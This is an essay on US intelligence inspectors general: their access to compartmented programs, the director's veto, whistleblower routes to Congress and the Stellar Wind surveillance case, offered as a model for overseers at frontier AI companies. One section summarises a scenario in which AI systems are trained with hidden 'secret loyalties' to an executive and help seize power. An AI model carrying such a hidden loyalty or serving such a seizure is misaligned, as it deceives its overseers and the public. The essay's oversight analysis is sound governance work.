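# Inspectors General in United States Intelligence Agencies as a Model for Overseers at AI Companies

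## What an inspector general does, and why secret programs make the job hard

An inspector general (IG) in the United States government works inside a department or agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The job is harder in the intelligence agencies, which divide up their secrets so that hardly anyone sees all of them. Congress has had to give these agencies' inspectors general a legal right to see the separate parts. Companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier AI developers) also keep secrets, and some people who worry about what company leaders could do in secret have proposed a similar officer for these companies.

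### The office and its limits

The first inspectors general were one-off experiments. Congress set up an "Inspector General and Comptroller" at the State Department in 1959, and the Kennedy administration gave the Department of Agriculture an inspector general in 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the lasting model to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units that had failed to deal with it. A House committee recommended that a single official take over those units, report directly to the secretary and run no programs. Congress enacted this in 1976, did the same for the new Department of Energy a year later, and extended the idea to twelve departments and agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978.

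The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act argued that there is an "inherent conflict of interest" when the person who runs a program also commands the people who audit it. An administrator whose budget depends on good results would decide which bad results anyone hears about. Instructions to the departments had not solved this. The House Committee on Government Operations (1988) found in its ten-year review of the Act that departments and agencies had not followed longstanding requirements for independent internal audit.

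As of July 2026 there were 70 statutory IGs, whose offices Congress created by law rather than leaving the decision to their agencies. The 1978 Act governs 63 of them. Of these, 33 are "establishment" IGs, mostly at cabinet departments and larger agencies, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The other 30 serve "designated federal entities", mostly smaller bodies, whose heads appoint them. Separate statutes govern the remaining seven IGs. Five work for Congress's own agencies, such as the Capitol Police, and two work in intelligence.

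Inspectors general conduct audits, inspections, and investigations. An audit usually covers a whole program and has to meet the strictest rules of evidence. An inspection looks at one site or one aspect of a program. An investigation examines what particular people did and can end in dismissal or prosecution. When complaints spread about how long veterans waited for care, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general audited waiting times at several medical facilities across one region, inspected care at one facility in Alaska, and investigated an allegation that staff at a North Carolina hospital had manipulated the figures.

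The 1978 Act is now in the U.S. Code, starting with the section *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*. An IG works under the "general supervision" of only the agency's head, or the deputy if the head delegates the task. Neither may stop the IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, except that in some agencies the head may do so on national security grounds, which matters a good deal for intelligence agencies. IGs can read the agency's records directly, put witnesses under oath, hire their own staff, and take complaints from employees, whose identities they must protect.

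IGs cannot give orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties and responsibilities*, an IG recommends corrective action to the agency's head and to the committees of Congress that oversee the agency. Managers may study the recommendation, conclude that nothing needs doing, and close the matter. An IG who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must pass the case to the Attorney General. The office therefore depends on other people to read its reports and act on them, such as an agency head who would prefer not to explain an ignored warning, or a committee that controls the agency's money.

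This weakness exists for a good reason. An IG who ran programs would soon be auditing his own work, the conflict of interest that Congress set out to remove. The legal opinion *Inspector General Authority to Conduct Regulatory Investigations* applies the same reasoning to the Labor Department, whose IG may examine how the department carries out its regulatory investigations but may not carry them out himself. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about recent efforts to have IGs help design anti-fraud systems that they may later have to criticise.

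Since IGs depend on people reading their reports, the reporting rules are fairly strict. Twice a year, an IG under the 1978 Act sends the agency's head a report that includes earlier recommendations still outstanding. The head has 30 days to forward it to Congress and may add comments but not alter the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the IG reports to the head at once, and the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This is known as the seven-day letter. Reporting to both the agency head and Congress causes friction, as the Senate committee expected in 1978, but the committee judged that the advantages far outweighed the risks.

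### Compartments and need to know

An inspector general can do all of this only if they can find out what the agency is doing, which is often the hardest part of the job in an intelligence agency.

The government classifies its secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage their release would do to national security. A clearance is the government's judgment that it can trust a person with material up to a given level, but under the rule of need to know, a cleared person sees only what their task requires. Agencies keep information about their most sensitive work in compartments, which are open only to people the agency has admitted individually, whatever their clearance. Officials call this admission "reading in", and it usually involves a briefing and a signed promise of secrecy.

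Suppose an agency has found a way to copy the messages that a foreign embassy sends home. The engineer who maintains the equipment knows how the copying works but never reads the messages, which go to a translator who does not know how they were obtained. A budget officer sees a code name and a sum of money. An analyst with the same Top Secret clearance works on a different country and does not know the program exists. If the embassy's government recruits the translator, it learns which messages the Americans have read but still cannot find the equipment. The director and a handful of senior people know how the program works, what it collects, what it costs and its legal basis.

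Now suppose those senior people use the same equipment against the President's political opponents. The engineer sees a machine doing what it did last month, and the budget officer sees the same code name with a slightly larger sum. Whoever handles the new messages may well be uneasy, but can easily believe that a court approved the work in some document that only the senior people may see. Because each of them sees only a part of the program, and that part looks lawful, the only people who could recognise the abuse are the ones who ordered it.

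The secrecy in this example is justified because it limits what a spy can steal, but it also unintentionally limits what honest employees can notice. It weakens nearly every tool that an inspector general has. IGs rely on complaints, and here few employees know enough to complain. Those who do may fear that talking to the IG's staff would itself be a breach if the staff are not on the list. A right to records is of little use to an IG who does not know which records to ask for. And the people who run the program often have the main say over who joins the list, so the IG may need their permission to get access.

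Secrecy mostly removes the publicity that makes managers at other agencies take an inspector general's recommendations seriously. IGs under the 1978 Act must post their audit reports online within three days of sending them to the agency's head, leaving out material that the law forbids them to disclose. The Congressional Research Service finds no such duty in the statutes for the CIA's inspector general or for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), who covers the intelligence agencies as a group. The readers who matter most for their reports are the House and Senate intelligence committees, which can do little about a report they don't receive.

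An agency can fairly argue that every person given access to a secret program, including an auditor, is one more whom a foreign service might recruit. But an inspector general and a few cleared staff add little risk compared with the engineers, contractors and analysts whom a large program needs anyway, so it is much harder to justify on security grounds excluding the inspector general while admitting all of them.

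### Who inspects the intelligence agencies

Several inspectors general oversee American intelligence. Some agencies have their own IG, and others fall under their parent department's IG. The IC IG works across all of them from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director heads the intelligence community. The IG offices differ in their legal basis and in who fills the post.

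| Inspector general | Legal footing | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community (IC IG) | Own statute, 2010 | President, with Senate consent |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Own statute, 1989 | President, with Senate consent |
| National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications | 1978 Act, establishment IG since 2014 | President, with Senate consent |
| National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites | 1978 Act, establishment IG since 2014 | President, with Senate consent |
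| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1978 Act, designated federal entity since 2010 | The agency's director |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and imagery | 1978 Act, designated federal entity since 2010 | The agency's director |
| Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security | 1978 Act, establishment IGs | President, with Senate consent |

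The last column may matter most, because at the DIA and the NGA the director chooses the person who will audit the director's programs. The NSA and the NRO had the same arrangement from 2010 until Congress moved them into the other class in 2014. Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of Congress's audit agency, told a House subcommittee in 2009 that an IG is more independent the further the appointing authority is from the body under audit. Others have answered that appointment by the President can politicise the job. Both points seem right. Appointment by the President makes an IG more independent when the problem is an agency's wasteful contract, but not when it is a secret program that the President ordered.

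The offices also overlap. The Defense Department's IG has authority over the whole department, including the four agencies in the table that belong to it and have their own IGs. The FBI has no IG of its own, so its staff go to the Justice Department's. The IC IG chairs a forum that sorts out who takes which case and, according to ODNI's published list, includes eleven other offices. Because of the overlap, an employee who distrusts one inspector general can often go to another. *5 USC Appendix 8H*, an older text of the law, allowed NSA staff with an urgent complaint for Congress to take it to the Defense Department's IG.

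### The same difficulty at an AI company

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Training methods are also valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Frontier AI developers therefore limit who can access the weights and who knows the methods, for much the same reason that the agency in the example limits who knows about the embassy.

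In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that circle to shrink further, and they worry about the people who will keep access. When they wrote, many employees could use a company's newest models with few safeguards, and the public got a restricted version some months later. They expect companies to cut off most of their own staff as models become good at hacking or designing weapons. A chief executive could demand an exemption, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. If AI systems then take over the research, the company will no longer have the employees who needed access to do their jobs.

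The paper describes two ways this could lead to a seizure of power. In the first, a few people with sole use of far better tools for hacking, weapons design or political strategy turn them against the state. The second involves what the paper calls secret loyalties. An executive whose researchers are obedient AI systems tells them to train the next model to work for him while seeming to serve everybody. That model does the same to its successor, and eventually systems with this hidden loyalty run government offices and military robots. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and their reluctance has been a check. In both cases, machines that obey one person would remove that check.

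This forecast is built from scenarios, and it explicitly assumes AI far more capable than that of spring 2025 and, for the second route, wide use of it in government and the armed forces. The paper also concedes that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025, because the work took too much skilled labour to go unnoticed. Much of the argument depends on this point. If a company keeps a large research staff who can see one another's work, the danger is much smaller. If it doesn't, the company comes to resemble the embassy program without the engineer and the translator.

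A more modest worry is that, even if nobody is planning a coup, an executive can know things about the company's models that nobody in a position to object knows. Forethought noted in 2025 that no rule required a company to tell the public how capable its internal models were. Security against theft doesn't address this problem because it is aimed at outsiders, so Forethought wants protections that hold against senior executives as well as spies.

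An older answer to the same difficulty is an inspector general (IG) with the right to enter every compartment. Could such an officer catch a company leader who was using secrecy to gather power? The intelligence agencies have tried a version of this since Congress gave the CIA a statutory IG in 1989. Their experience bears on whether the officer learns of a secret program at all, who can halt the inquiry, whom the officer may tell, and what happens when someone powerful wants the officer removed.

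## The 2010 law: what the intelligence community inspector general may see, and who may stop the work

Congress provided for the first inspector general in ODNI in the 2004 law that reorganised American intelligence. That inspector general had authority only over ODNI, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the post had substantially less authority and independence than the present one. In October 2010 Congress replaced it with the IC IG, who covers every program and activity within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, usually cited as section 3033.

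### Access to people and records

Under section 3033, the IC IG may question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, as far as the work requires it. The IC IG has "direct access" to all records and other material related to the programs the office oversees, and can put witnesses under oath. The IC IG can also inspect an agency and enter any place it occupies, after reasonable notice to the agency's head and in coordination with the agency's own IG.

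The most important clause for secret programs provides that the level of classification or compartmentation of information is not, "in and of itself", a sufficient reason to deny the IC IG access to it. In the example of the copied embassy messages, the program's managers could turn away an analyst with a Top Secret clearance because the analyst was not on the list, but they could not turn away the IC IG for that reason. The IC IG could ask the budget officer about the code name, ask the engineer where the messages go, and then ask the senior people for the document that makes the work lawful.

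Because of the words "in and of itself", officials may still argue that the material is unrelated to a program under the DNI's authority, or that some other law forbids them to hand it over. Congress also set no deadline for producing records. The IC IG has "direct and prompt" access to the director but only "direct" access to documents, so an agency can agree that the IC IG is entitled to a file and then take months to provide it.

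Employees who fail to cooperate can lose their jobs, and contractors can lose their contracts. The DNI, or another official on the DNI's recommendation, must take "appropriate administrative actions"; the IC IG does not make that decision. The penalty is therefore a serious threat to a middle manager who hides a file on his own initiative, but hardly a threat to one who hides it because the director asked him to.

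The IC IG also cannot take an agency to court. The office may issue subpoenas to private companies and individuals, which a federal district court can enforce, but it may not subpoena any intelligence agency or any part of ODNI, and it has to get information from the rest of the federal government by other means. It could therefore compel a telephone company to produce records of a surveillance program, but could not compel the agency that ran the program to do so. The IC IG needs the DNI's concurrence to ask other federal, state or local agencies for help, and a federal agency has to help only so far as is practicable and other rules allow. Officials of the same government normally take disagreements to a common superior. For the IC IG, that is the DNI or the President, either of whom may have approved the program in question.

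If the IC IG and an agency's own inspector general both have authority over a matter, they must quickly settle which of them takes it. They may ask the forum of intelligence IGs for help, but the forum has no power over its members. If the dispute remains unresolved, the DNI and the head of the affected department decide, so two officials whose programs may be under examination choose who examines them. Whichever IG does the work must send the results to any other IG who could have done it.

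In December 2024, Congress addressed one reason people might be afraid to answer the IC IG's questions. Under the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, someone who gives the IC IG classified information that they had no clearance or authority to see has made an authorised disclosure, as long as they follow the security procedures. They break neither their secrecy agreement nor the laws against unauthorised disclosure. This helps an employee who comes across a program they were never admitted to, and who might otherwise have had to admit a breach of their own to report a worse one. The protection does not cover careless handling, so an employee can still be in trouble for taking the documents home.

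The Defense Department runs some of its most sensitive work as special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than the classification level alone would require. Section 3033 does not mention these programs by name, though the word "compartmentation" seems to cover any that fall within the DNI's authority. In its report on the intelligence bill for 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) described a plan for a Defense Department official with "complete and unrestricted access" to information on the department's intelligence and other sensitive activities, "including special access programs". This access clause was more explicit than the IC IG's, but the official would have been much less independent than an inspector general, because the Secretary of Defense or a delegate would have designated a civilian employee for the role.

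Even with a clear right of access, section 3033 does not exempt the IC IG's staff from being read in to programs under the agencies' own security rules. The officials who control a program's access list can therefore delay an inquiry considerably without ever refusing access.

### The director's veto

The IC IG works under the "general supervision" of the DNI. Section 3033 has no equivalent of the 1978 Act's general ban on stopping an inspector general's work. Congress let the IC IG decide which inquiries to conduct but gave the DNI one way to override those decisions.

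The Director of National Intelligence may prohibit the intelligence community inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing any investigation, inspection, audit or review if the director determines that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests of the United States. The director does not need anyone else's agreement. The law does not define those interests, and it makes no exception for an inquiry into the director's own conduct.

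The director must then send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons for the decision within seven days, classified as appropriate. The director must also tell the IC IG when the statement goes to the committees, and must provide a copy as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allows. The IC IG may send the committees comments, but might have to do so without having seen all of the director's reasons.

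The veto has a reasonable justification. Suppose an aide to a foreign minister is passing documents to the CIA, and only five people know the aide's name. An audit of the payments would reveal it to several more, and their questions might leave traces that the foreign government could notice. A director might sensibly want the auditors to wait until the aide is safe. Presidents have also long claimed final authority over who sees national security secrets, and a law with no exception would have invited a constitutional fight that the inspector general might well have lost.

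Even so, the veto is a check on the director, because using it alerts people outside the executive branch. The committees may not have known that the IC IG was worried about a particular program, or even that the program existed, but within a week of the veto they have a written explanation from the director. They can then question the director in a closed hearing, ask the IC IG what the inquiry had found, and press for Congress to cut off the program's money. A director with something to hide would therefore do better to stall than to use the formal veto.

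The check depends on the committees, which cannot lift the veto. If the majority on both committees supports the President, the committees may do nothing. Because the statements are classified, members of the minority cannot easily make them public, and outsiders cannot tell how often directors have used the veto, if at all.

The most worrying use of the veto would be by a director who is the subject of the inquiry. In that case the committees should already know about the inquiry, because the IC IG must notify them immediately when one focuses on the head of an intelligence agency, or on any current or former intelligence official whose post the President or the DNI fills. A veto would then come after the committees had received a report, which would make it much harder to pass off as routine. The duty covers only intelligence officials, so the committees get no such early warning if the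 person behind the program works at the White House.

The CIA's inspector general works under very similar rules. The CIA's director holds the same veto and must send the intelligence committees the same statement within seven days. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* also requires the CIA's IG to report to the committees any disagreement with the director that affects the IG's work and that the two cannot resolve.

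Congress made a different arrangement for the Defense Department. When an inquiry by the department's IG requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, or a few other kinds of secret, the 1978 Act puts the IG under the direction of the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary may stop the work to preserve national security interests (the Act omits the word "vital"). The IG then has 30 days to report this to Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give reasons. The committees could therefore wait two months for an explanation that the DNI would have to give them within a week, although they would read the inspector general's account first. The DNI's version is probably more dangerous for somebody trying to hide an abuse, because the committees hear sooner and the director has to commit to a reason before knowing what the IC IG will say about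 it.

### Reports to Congress and the access certification

A director who does not want to use the veto might instead withhold records or hold back the IC IG's findings. The reporting rules make this harder, though some reports still go through the director's office.

The IC IG's regular reports, due by April 30 and October 31, go through the director to the intelligence committees within 30 days, much as other inspectors general's reports go through their agency's head. Each must list every inquiry from the previous six months by title or subject and describe significant problems. The list is useful because the chairman, vice chairman or senior minority member of either committee can request any of the IC IG's reports, and the director must then submit it. The senior minority member can therefore get a report even if the majority does not want to see it.

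The report must also certify whether the IC IG has had "full and direct access" to all information relevant to the work. Since the IC IG has to answer either way, the committees should notice a refusal to certify full access or a missing certification. An inspector general who stops certifying full access after years of doing so can warn the committees without disclosing any secrets.

The certification can come months after a refusal. If an agency refuses a file in early April, the IC IG need not mention it in the regular report until the end of October, and the director can hold that report until the end of November. A more basic weakness is that an inspector general can certify only what they know. An IC IG who has never heard of a compartment will truthfully report full access, because nobody has refused anything.

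The law has a faster rule for open refusals. If the IC IG has exhausted all possible alternatives and still cannot get significant documents, they must immediately notify the intelligence committees and send them a report. The same applies if the IC IG and the director cannot resolve a disagreement that affects the IC IG's work. These reports do not go through the director, so in principle a director who ignores a request ends up with much the same audience as one who vetoes the inquiry. In practice, an agency can use the "all possible alternatives" condition to delay a report. It can offer some of the documents, then a summary, then a meeting, and after each offer the IC IG has to consider whether any alternatives remain.

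Like other inspectors general, the IC IG reports possible crimes to the Attorney General, but must also tell the committees if the suspect is one of the senior officials covered by the early-warning rule. The committees also learn of the Justice Department's decision on whether to prosecute that official. But the law requires the IC IG to send the director a copy of every report to the Attorney General, with no exception for a report about the director.

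The public has no right to read these reports, and the IC IG must prepare an unclassified version of the semiannual report only "as appropriate". The office has released some, such as the *ICIG Semiannual Report April 2021 to September 2021*. The only information section 3033 requires on ODNI's website is about the office itself, including how to contact it.

### How an employee's complaint reaches Congress

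The reports described so far depend on the inspector general noticing a problem. Employees may know of one first, but an employee who telephones a member of Congress about a secret program may be making an unauthorised disclosure. Congress set up a lawful route in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA). Despite its title, the act created a process for complaints but gave complainants no specific protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. A 2012 presidential directive introduced the first specific protections against reprisal, and Congress wrote them into law in the intelligence act for 2014. In 2018, Congress turned to gaps in the protection of contractors.

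Employees can use this route to report an "urgent concern". The main kind is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of the law or deficiency in a federal intelligence activity, if it involves national security and is more than a difference of opinion about policy. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity, deliberately withholding an important fact about it from Congress, and punishing an employee for reporting an urgent concern also count. For example, an employee could report that officials misled the committees about the size of a surveillance program, but not simply that the program is unwise.

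In 2022, Congress widened the definition of an urgent concern. Until then, the problem had to involve classified information and fall within the DNI's responsibility. Congress also made the IC IG the only official in the executive branch who may determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern, so the director's lawyers cannot dismiss one by declaring that it is about something else. A parallel law for the other intelligence IGs, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, still requires classified information, so the same complaint might qualify at the IC IG's office but not at the NSA's.

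Under the present text of section 3033, a complaint goes through the following steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the complaint in writing, with the IC IG's help if needed | Employee | No limit |
| Confirms that they intend to report it to Congress | Employee | No limit |
| Decides whether the complaint appears credible, and sends the decision and the complaint to the DNI | IC IG | 14 days from the employee's confirmation |
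| Forwards both to the intelligence committees, with any comments | DNI | 7 days from receipt |
| If the IC IG did not find the complaint credible, or passed it on inaccurately: gives the DNI, through the IC IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the intention to contact the committees | Employee | No limit |
| Tells the employee, through the IC IG, how to contact the committees securely | DNI | No limit |
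| Contacts one or both committees, following those directions | Employee | No limit |

The IC IG must also tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it.

This procedure is fairly strong when the IC IG finds a complaint credible. The test is whether the complaint "appears" credible, which an office can reasonably judge in two weeks without a full investigation. The director may add comments but has no authority to reject or edit the complaint, even without believing it, and the committees should have it within 21 days of the employee's confirmation.

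Since the changes of December 2024, the 14 days have run from the employee's confirmation. Before that they ran from the day the IC IG received the complaint, which is the rule given in ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. The newer rule lets a nervous employee talk to the IC IG before deciding whether to involve Congress. But the law sets no date by which the IC IG must ask for confirmation, so the start of the 14 days could be delayed. The same changes opened the route to former employees, for matters that arose while they were employed. That could make a real difference, since former employees have much less to fear from the director.

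When the IC IG does not find a complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first tell the director what the complaint is and wait for instructions on how to deliver it. Some instructions are necessary, because an employee who describes a secret program to committee staff over an ordinary telephone line could do more damage than the abuse they are reporting. Somebody has to arrange a secure room and check that the listeners have the right clearances. But the law sets no deadline for these instructions, although it gives the director seven days to forward a credible complaint, so a director can stall a complaint by delaying them. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, made while she was director, later raised this problem. Congress could have solved much of it by having the committees' own security staff give the instructions, or by setting a deadline after which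 the employee could go ahead.

Courts may not review anything that the director or the IC IG does under this procedure. In 2014, Congress gave employees the right to tell any member of the intelligence committees, or the committees' staff, that they have made a submission to the IC IG and on what date. They don't need permission, and this information discloses nothing secret. A committee that knows a complaint exists can keep track of how long it has been pending and ask the director where it is. This is a small right, but it is probably the procedure's best protection against a complaint being lost.

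Reprisal for a complaint is illegal, unless the employee knew that the complaint was false or didn't care whether it was true. The IC IG may not reveal the employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable in an investigation or is made to Justice Department officials who are deciding on a prosecution. These exceptions are sensible, but the protection may be weak in a compartment of a dozen people, because a manager who reads the complaint may be able to work out who wrote it from what the writer knew.

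An employee may also take a complaint to their own agency's IG, and the IC IG might never hear of it. In December 2019 Congress gave the IC IG a year to set up a system for learning, in near real time, of whistleblower complaints made to other IGs about the DNI's programs. Before using the system, the IC IG had to issue written policies to protect whistleblowers' privacy. An office with such a system might notice that complaints at several agencies concern the same program, which none of the complainants could know.

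### Appointment, staff and money

An inspector general with all these powers could still be useless if the director appointed them, picked their lawyers and set their budget. Congress separately addressed each of these, in addition to providing that only the President may remove the IC IG.

The President nominates the IC IG, subject to Senate confirmation, and must choose for integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, law and investigation, without regard to political affiliation. The same rules apply to other inspectors general whom the President appoints, but Congress also required the IC IG to have prior experience in intelligence or national security. The added requirement is sensible, because a newcomer could easily accept a bad excuse for keeping a program secret. But it also makes the IC IG more likely to have friends and former colleagues in the agencies under inspection.

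The IC IG appoints a counsel who reports to the IC IG, or borrows one from another inspector general or from the inspectors general's council. This matters because an agency that refuses to hand over a file usually gives a legal reason, and an IC IG who had to rely on the DNI's general counsel to assess it would be getting advice from the other side of the dispute.

The IC IG also has the final say on hiring and other personnel decisions, but the director allocates the office's budget and number of staff. Congress again left the decision to the director and required the director to report it. The office has its own account in the intelligence budget, and each year the IC IG sends the director an estimate of what the office needs. The director then tells the intelligence and appropriations committees what the IC IG asked for, what the director requested, and any comments from the IC IG, including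 whether the director's figure would substantially inhibit the office's work. If the director proposes a cut, Congress can restore the money.

The IC IG must make sure that the office's investigators hold the clearances they need, but the IC IG's power over personnel does not cover security decisions above the level of a component head within ODNI. Someone else can therefore decide that an investigator may not have a clearance, and without it the investigator cannot open the files that section 3033 entitles the office to see.

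## Inspectors general kept from records: the surveillance program after 2001 and the FBI dispute

From October 2001 to August 2002, the White House kept a large surveillance program from the inspector general of the National Security Agency, which ran the program. The inspector general could not request the program's records, or complain about being denied them, without knowing it existed. Around 2010, the FBI began refusing certain documents to the Justice Department's inspector general. He knew which documents he wanted and complained in public, and Congress eventually changed the law.

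### Who could know about the program

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a Top Secret order that let the NSA conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States without a court order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required approval from a special court, usually called the FISA court. Bush renewed the program, which had the cover name Stellar Wind, roughly every 45 days for more than five years. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, describes three "baskets" of information: the content of international telephone calls and emails, records of who telephoned whom and when, and similar records for emails. The NSA collected the records in bulk, but to collect content it needed grounds to link one party to al-Qaeda or an allied group.

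Most of what the public knows about how Stellar Wind was run comes from a joint review by the inspectors general of the NSA, the CIA, ODNI, and the Justice and Defense Departments. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) traces the program's access restrictions to the White House. Alberto Gonzales, the former White House counsel, told them that the President himself decided whether to admit anyone without an operational role.

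The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, could admit operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA to the program, and later passed that power to its manager. But in their longer classified account, the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) wrote that Hayden needed White House approval to admit members of Congress, judges of the FISA court, or his own inspector general.

The NSA's inspector general gained access to the program in August 2002. According to the agency's general counsel at the time, the President would not allow it any earlier. Hayden did not remember why, but thought access would have been inappropriate before the program's operations had settled down and while nobody knew how long it would last. He remembered having to "make a case" to the White House. The NSA inspector general's office later wrote a draft history of the program, which leaked in 2013. According to *Stellar Wind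 and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, published on the national security blog emptywheel, the office could not establish the exact reasons for the delay and suggested that Bush may not have wanted to admit an acting inspector general. But Joel Brenner became the permanent inspector general in April 2002 and still waited another four months for access.

At the Justice Department the list was even shorter. Until May 2003, apart from FBI staff, only Attorney General John Ashcroft, a lawyer named John Yoo, and James Baker, who headed the office that dealt with the FISA court, had access. The department's inspector general therefore had no access for at least the first nineteen months of the program. Baker got onto the list only after he came across "strange, unattributed" language and began to suspect that something was going on.

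### Oversight without an inspector general

Some people did oversee the program in its first ten months. The NSA's general counsel had access from the first day, and one of his deputies did most of the checking. The deputy reviewed proposed targets against the President's order and dealt with the Justice Department. The NSA reported three early violations, which it attributed to technical problems or mistakes in applying the order, and took steps to correct them.

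This was better than nothing, but the general counsel's office also advised the program's managers and supported the program's legality. Lawyers in that position can tell a manager that a target falls outside the order, but they are badly placed to tell Congress that their own advice was wrong. Congress had created inspectors general to separate the job of advising managers from the job of reporting problems to Congress.

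People outside the agency knew less. The four leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees had their first briefing on October 25, 2001. Hayden said that nobody at the many briefings over the following years ever suggested that he stop the program. Between January 2002 and January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the FISA court who knew of the program. Ashcroft told Royce Lamberth, the first judge to be informed, that the government was not asking the court to approve it.

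Each renewal of the surveillance program required a new assessment of the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote the early assessments without knowing that the program existed or what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph recommending that the President authorise the surveillance. He recalled first receiving this paragraph from a senior White House official. Because the program was compartmented, the analysts had no chance to object to this use of their work.

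### What the inspector general could do once admitted

Brenner wrote in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* (2021) that, after August 2002, Hayden showed him the President's orders and said he could read them in his office but not copy them. A few days later Brenner copied them anyway, because he was unwilling to answer for a huge surveillance program without a record of its terms. He kept the copies in a safe, and only he and two colleagues saw them.

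Brenner also decided against the usual practice of waiting a few years and then holding a formal audit, because he worried that the program was not keeping enough data to audit. His small team demanded written rules that they suspected did not exist, since that was the quickest way to get them written. They wanted a record of who approved every interception and on what facts.

The program's manager never refused outright but stalled with excuses. Brenner went to the program's offices and told the staff that the secret would come out eventually, and that they would then all have to testify to Congress and would need proof that they had followed the President's orders exactly. He says this won their cooperation. The account is his own, but it fits the official record of his office's work, which included ten reviews of the program's controls and three investigations of particular violations.

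In those reviews the office found mistakes but no intentional misuse. In 2005 it found that the list of approved domestic targets did not match the list of those actually under surveillance. Some targets had stayed on the surveillance list after analysts dropped them, some approved targets had never been added, and typing errors had put the wrong targets on it. In a 2006 sample, the office found no domestic target that failed the President's criteria. In March 2003 the office had recommended that Hayden report violations to the President, and it drafted the notices for him.

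That last finding is only partly reassuring. The office was checking whether the NSA had obeyed the President's orders. The more serious question was whether the orders were legal, and the office could not examine it properly because the White House would not show Brenner the legal opinion behind them. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a set of notes on the leaked draft, describes his attempt to get the opinion. In December 2003, Brenner and the NSA's deputy general counsel asked a Justice Department lawyer for it. The Vice President's counsel came to the meeting unexpectedly, refused, and said that any request must come from Hayden himself. He had earlier read a few paragraphs of the opinion over a secure telephone line to the NSA's general counsel, who had also asked for it.

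### What secrecy did to the legal review

Yoo wrote the opinion as a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the President and the Attorney General on what the law permits. The office's lawyers normally check one another's opinions before issuing them, but nobody else in the office had access to the program. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of his work on it from the press. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access to the program, without success.

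Nobody checked the opinion, and it contained serious mistakes. Yoo argued that FISA did not restrict the President in wartime because Congress had never clearly said it did. He did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. He also left out *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on how far a President can act against the wishes of Congress. He described some of the program's activities inaccurately, so his opinion did not cover what the NSA was doing.

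Yoo left in May 2003, and two new lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, gained access that year. They found these problems within months. Ashcroft realised that he had misunderstood the program he had been certifying. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy James Comey refused to certify it again. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff took the renewal order to Ashcroft's bedside, but he sent them away. Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and within a week Bush decided to change the program and end the activities that the department could not support.

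The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on one lawyer for the first legal review was "extraordinary and inappropriate". He also found that the White House's strict control of access had undermined the department's ability to do its job. The evidence for this is unusually good because the program was much the same in late 2003 as in 2002, and the main change was who could read about it.

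The secrecy may have been meant to protect a conclusion the White House had already reached, as Brenner believes. He wrote that the White House wanted to show how far the President's power went, and that Congress would readily have changed the law in 2002 if anyone had asked. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the Attorney General's signature would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program. Hayden also took comfort from the signature. Both men were relying on an approval based on a legal opinion that neither Hayden nor his inspector general was allowed to read.

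The restrictions also made the surveillance less useful. The CIA had given access to a disproportionate number of senior managers and too few of the analysts who could have used the results. FBI agents received leads without enough detail to know what to do with them. The Justice Department knew by 2002 that the program might affect what prosecutors had to disclose to defendants, but no terrorism prosecutor had access until mid-2004. The department's inspector general found that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though Hayden and other senior officials considered it very valuable.

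### The review that Congress ordered

*The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, tried to look into their part in it but had to give up because its staff could not get clearances. That July, Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the President made all decisions about access for people without an operational role. By that account, the President was deciding who could investigate the legal advice he had relied on.

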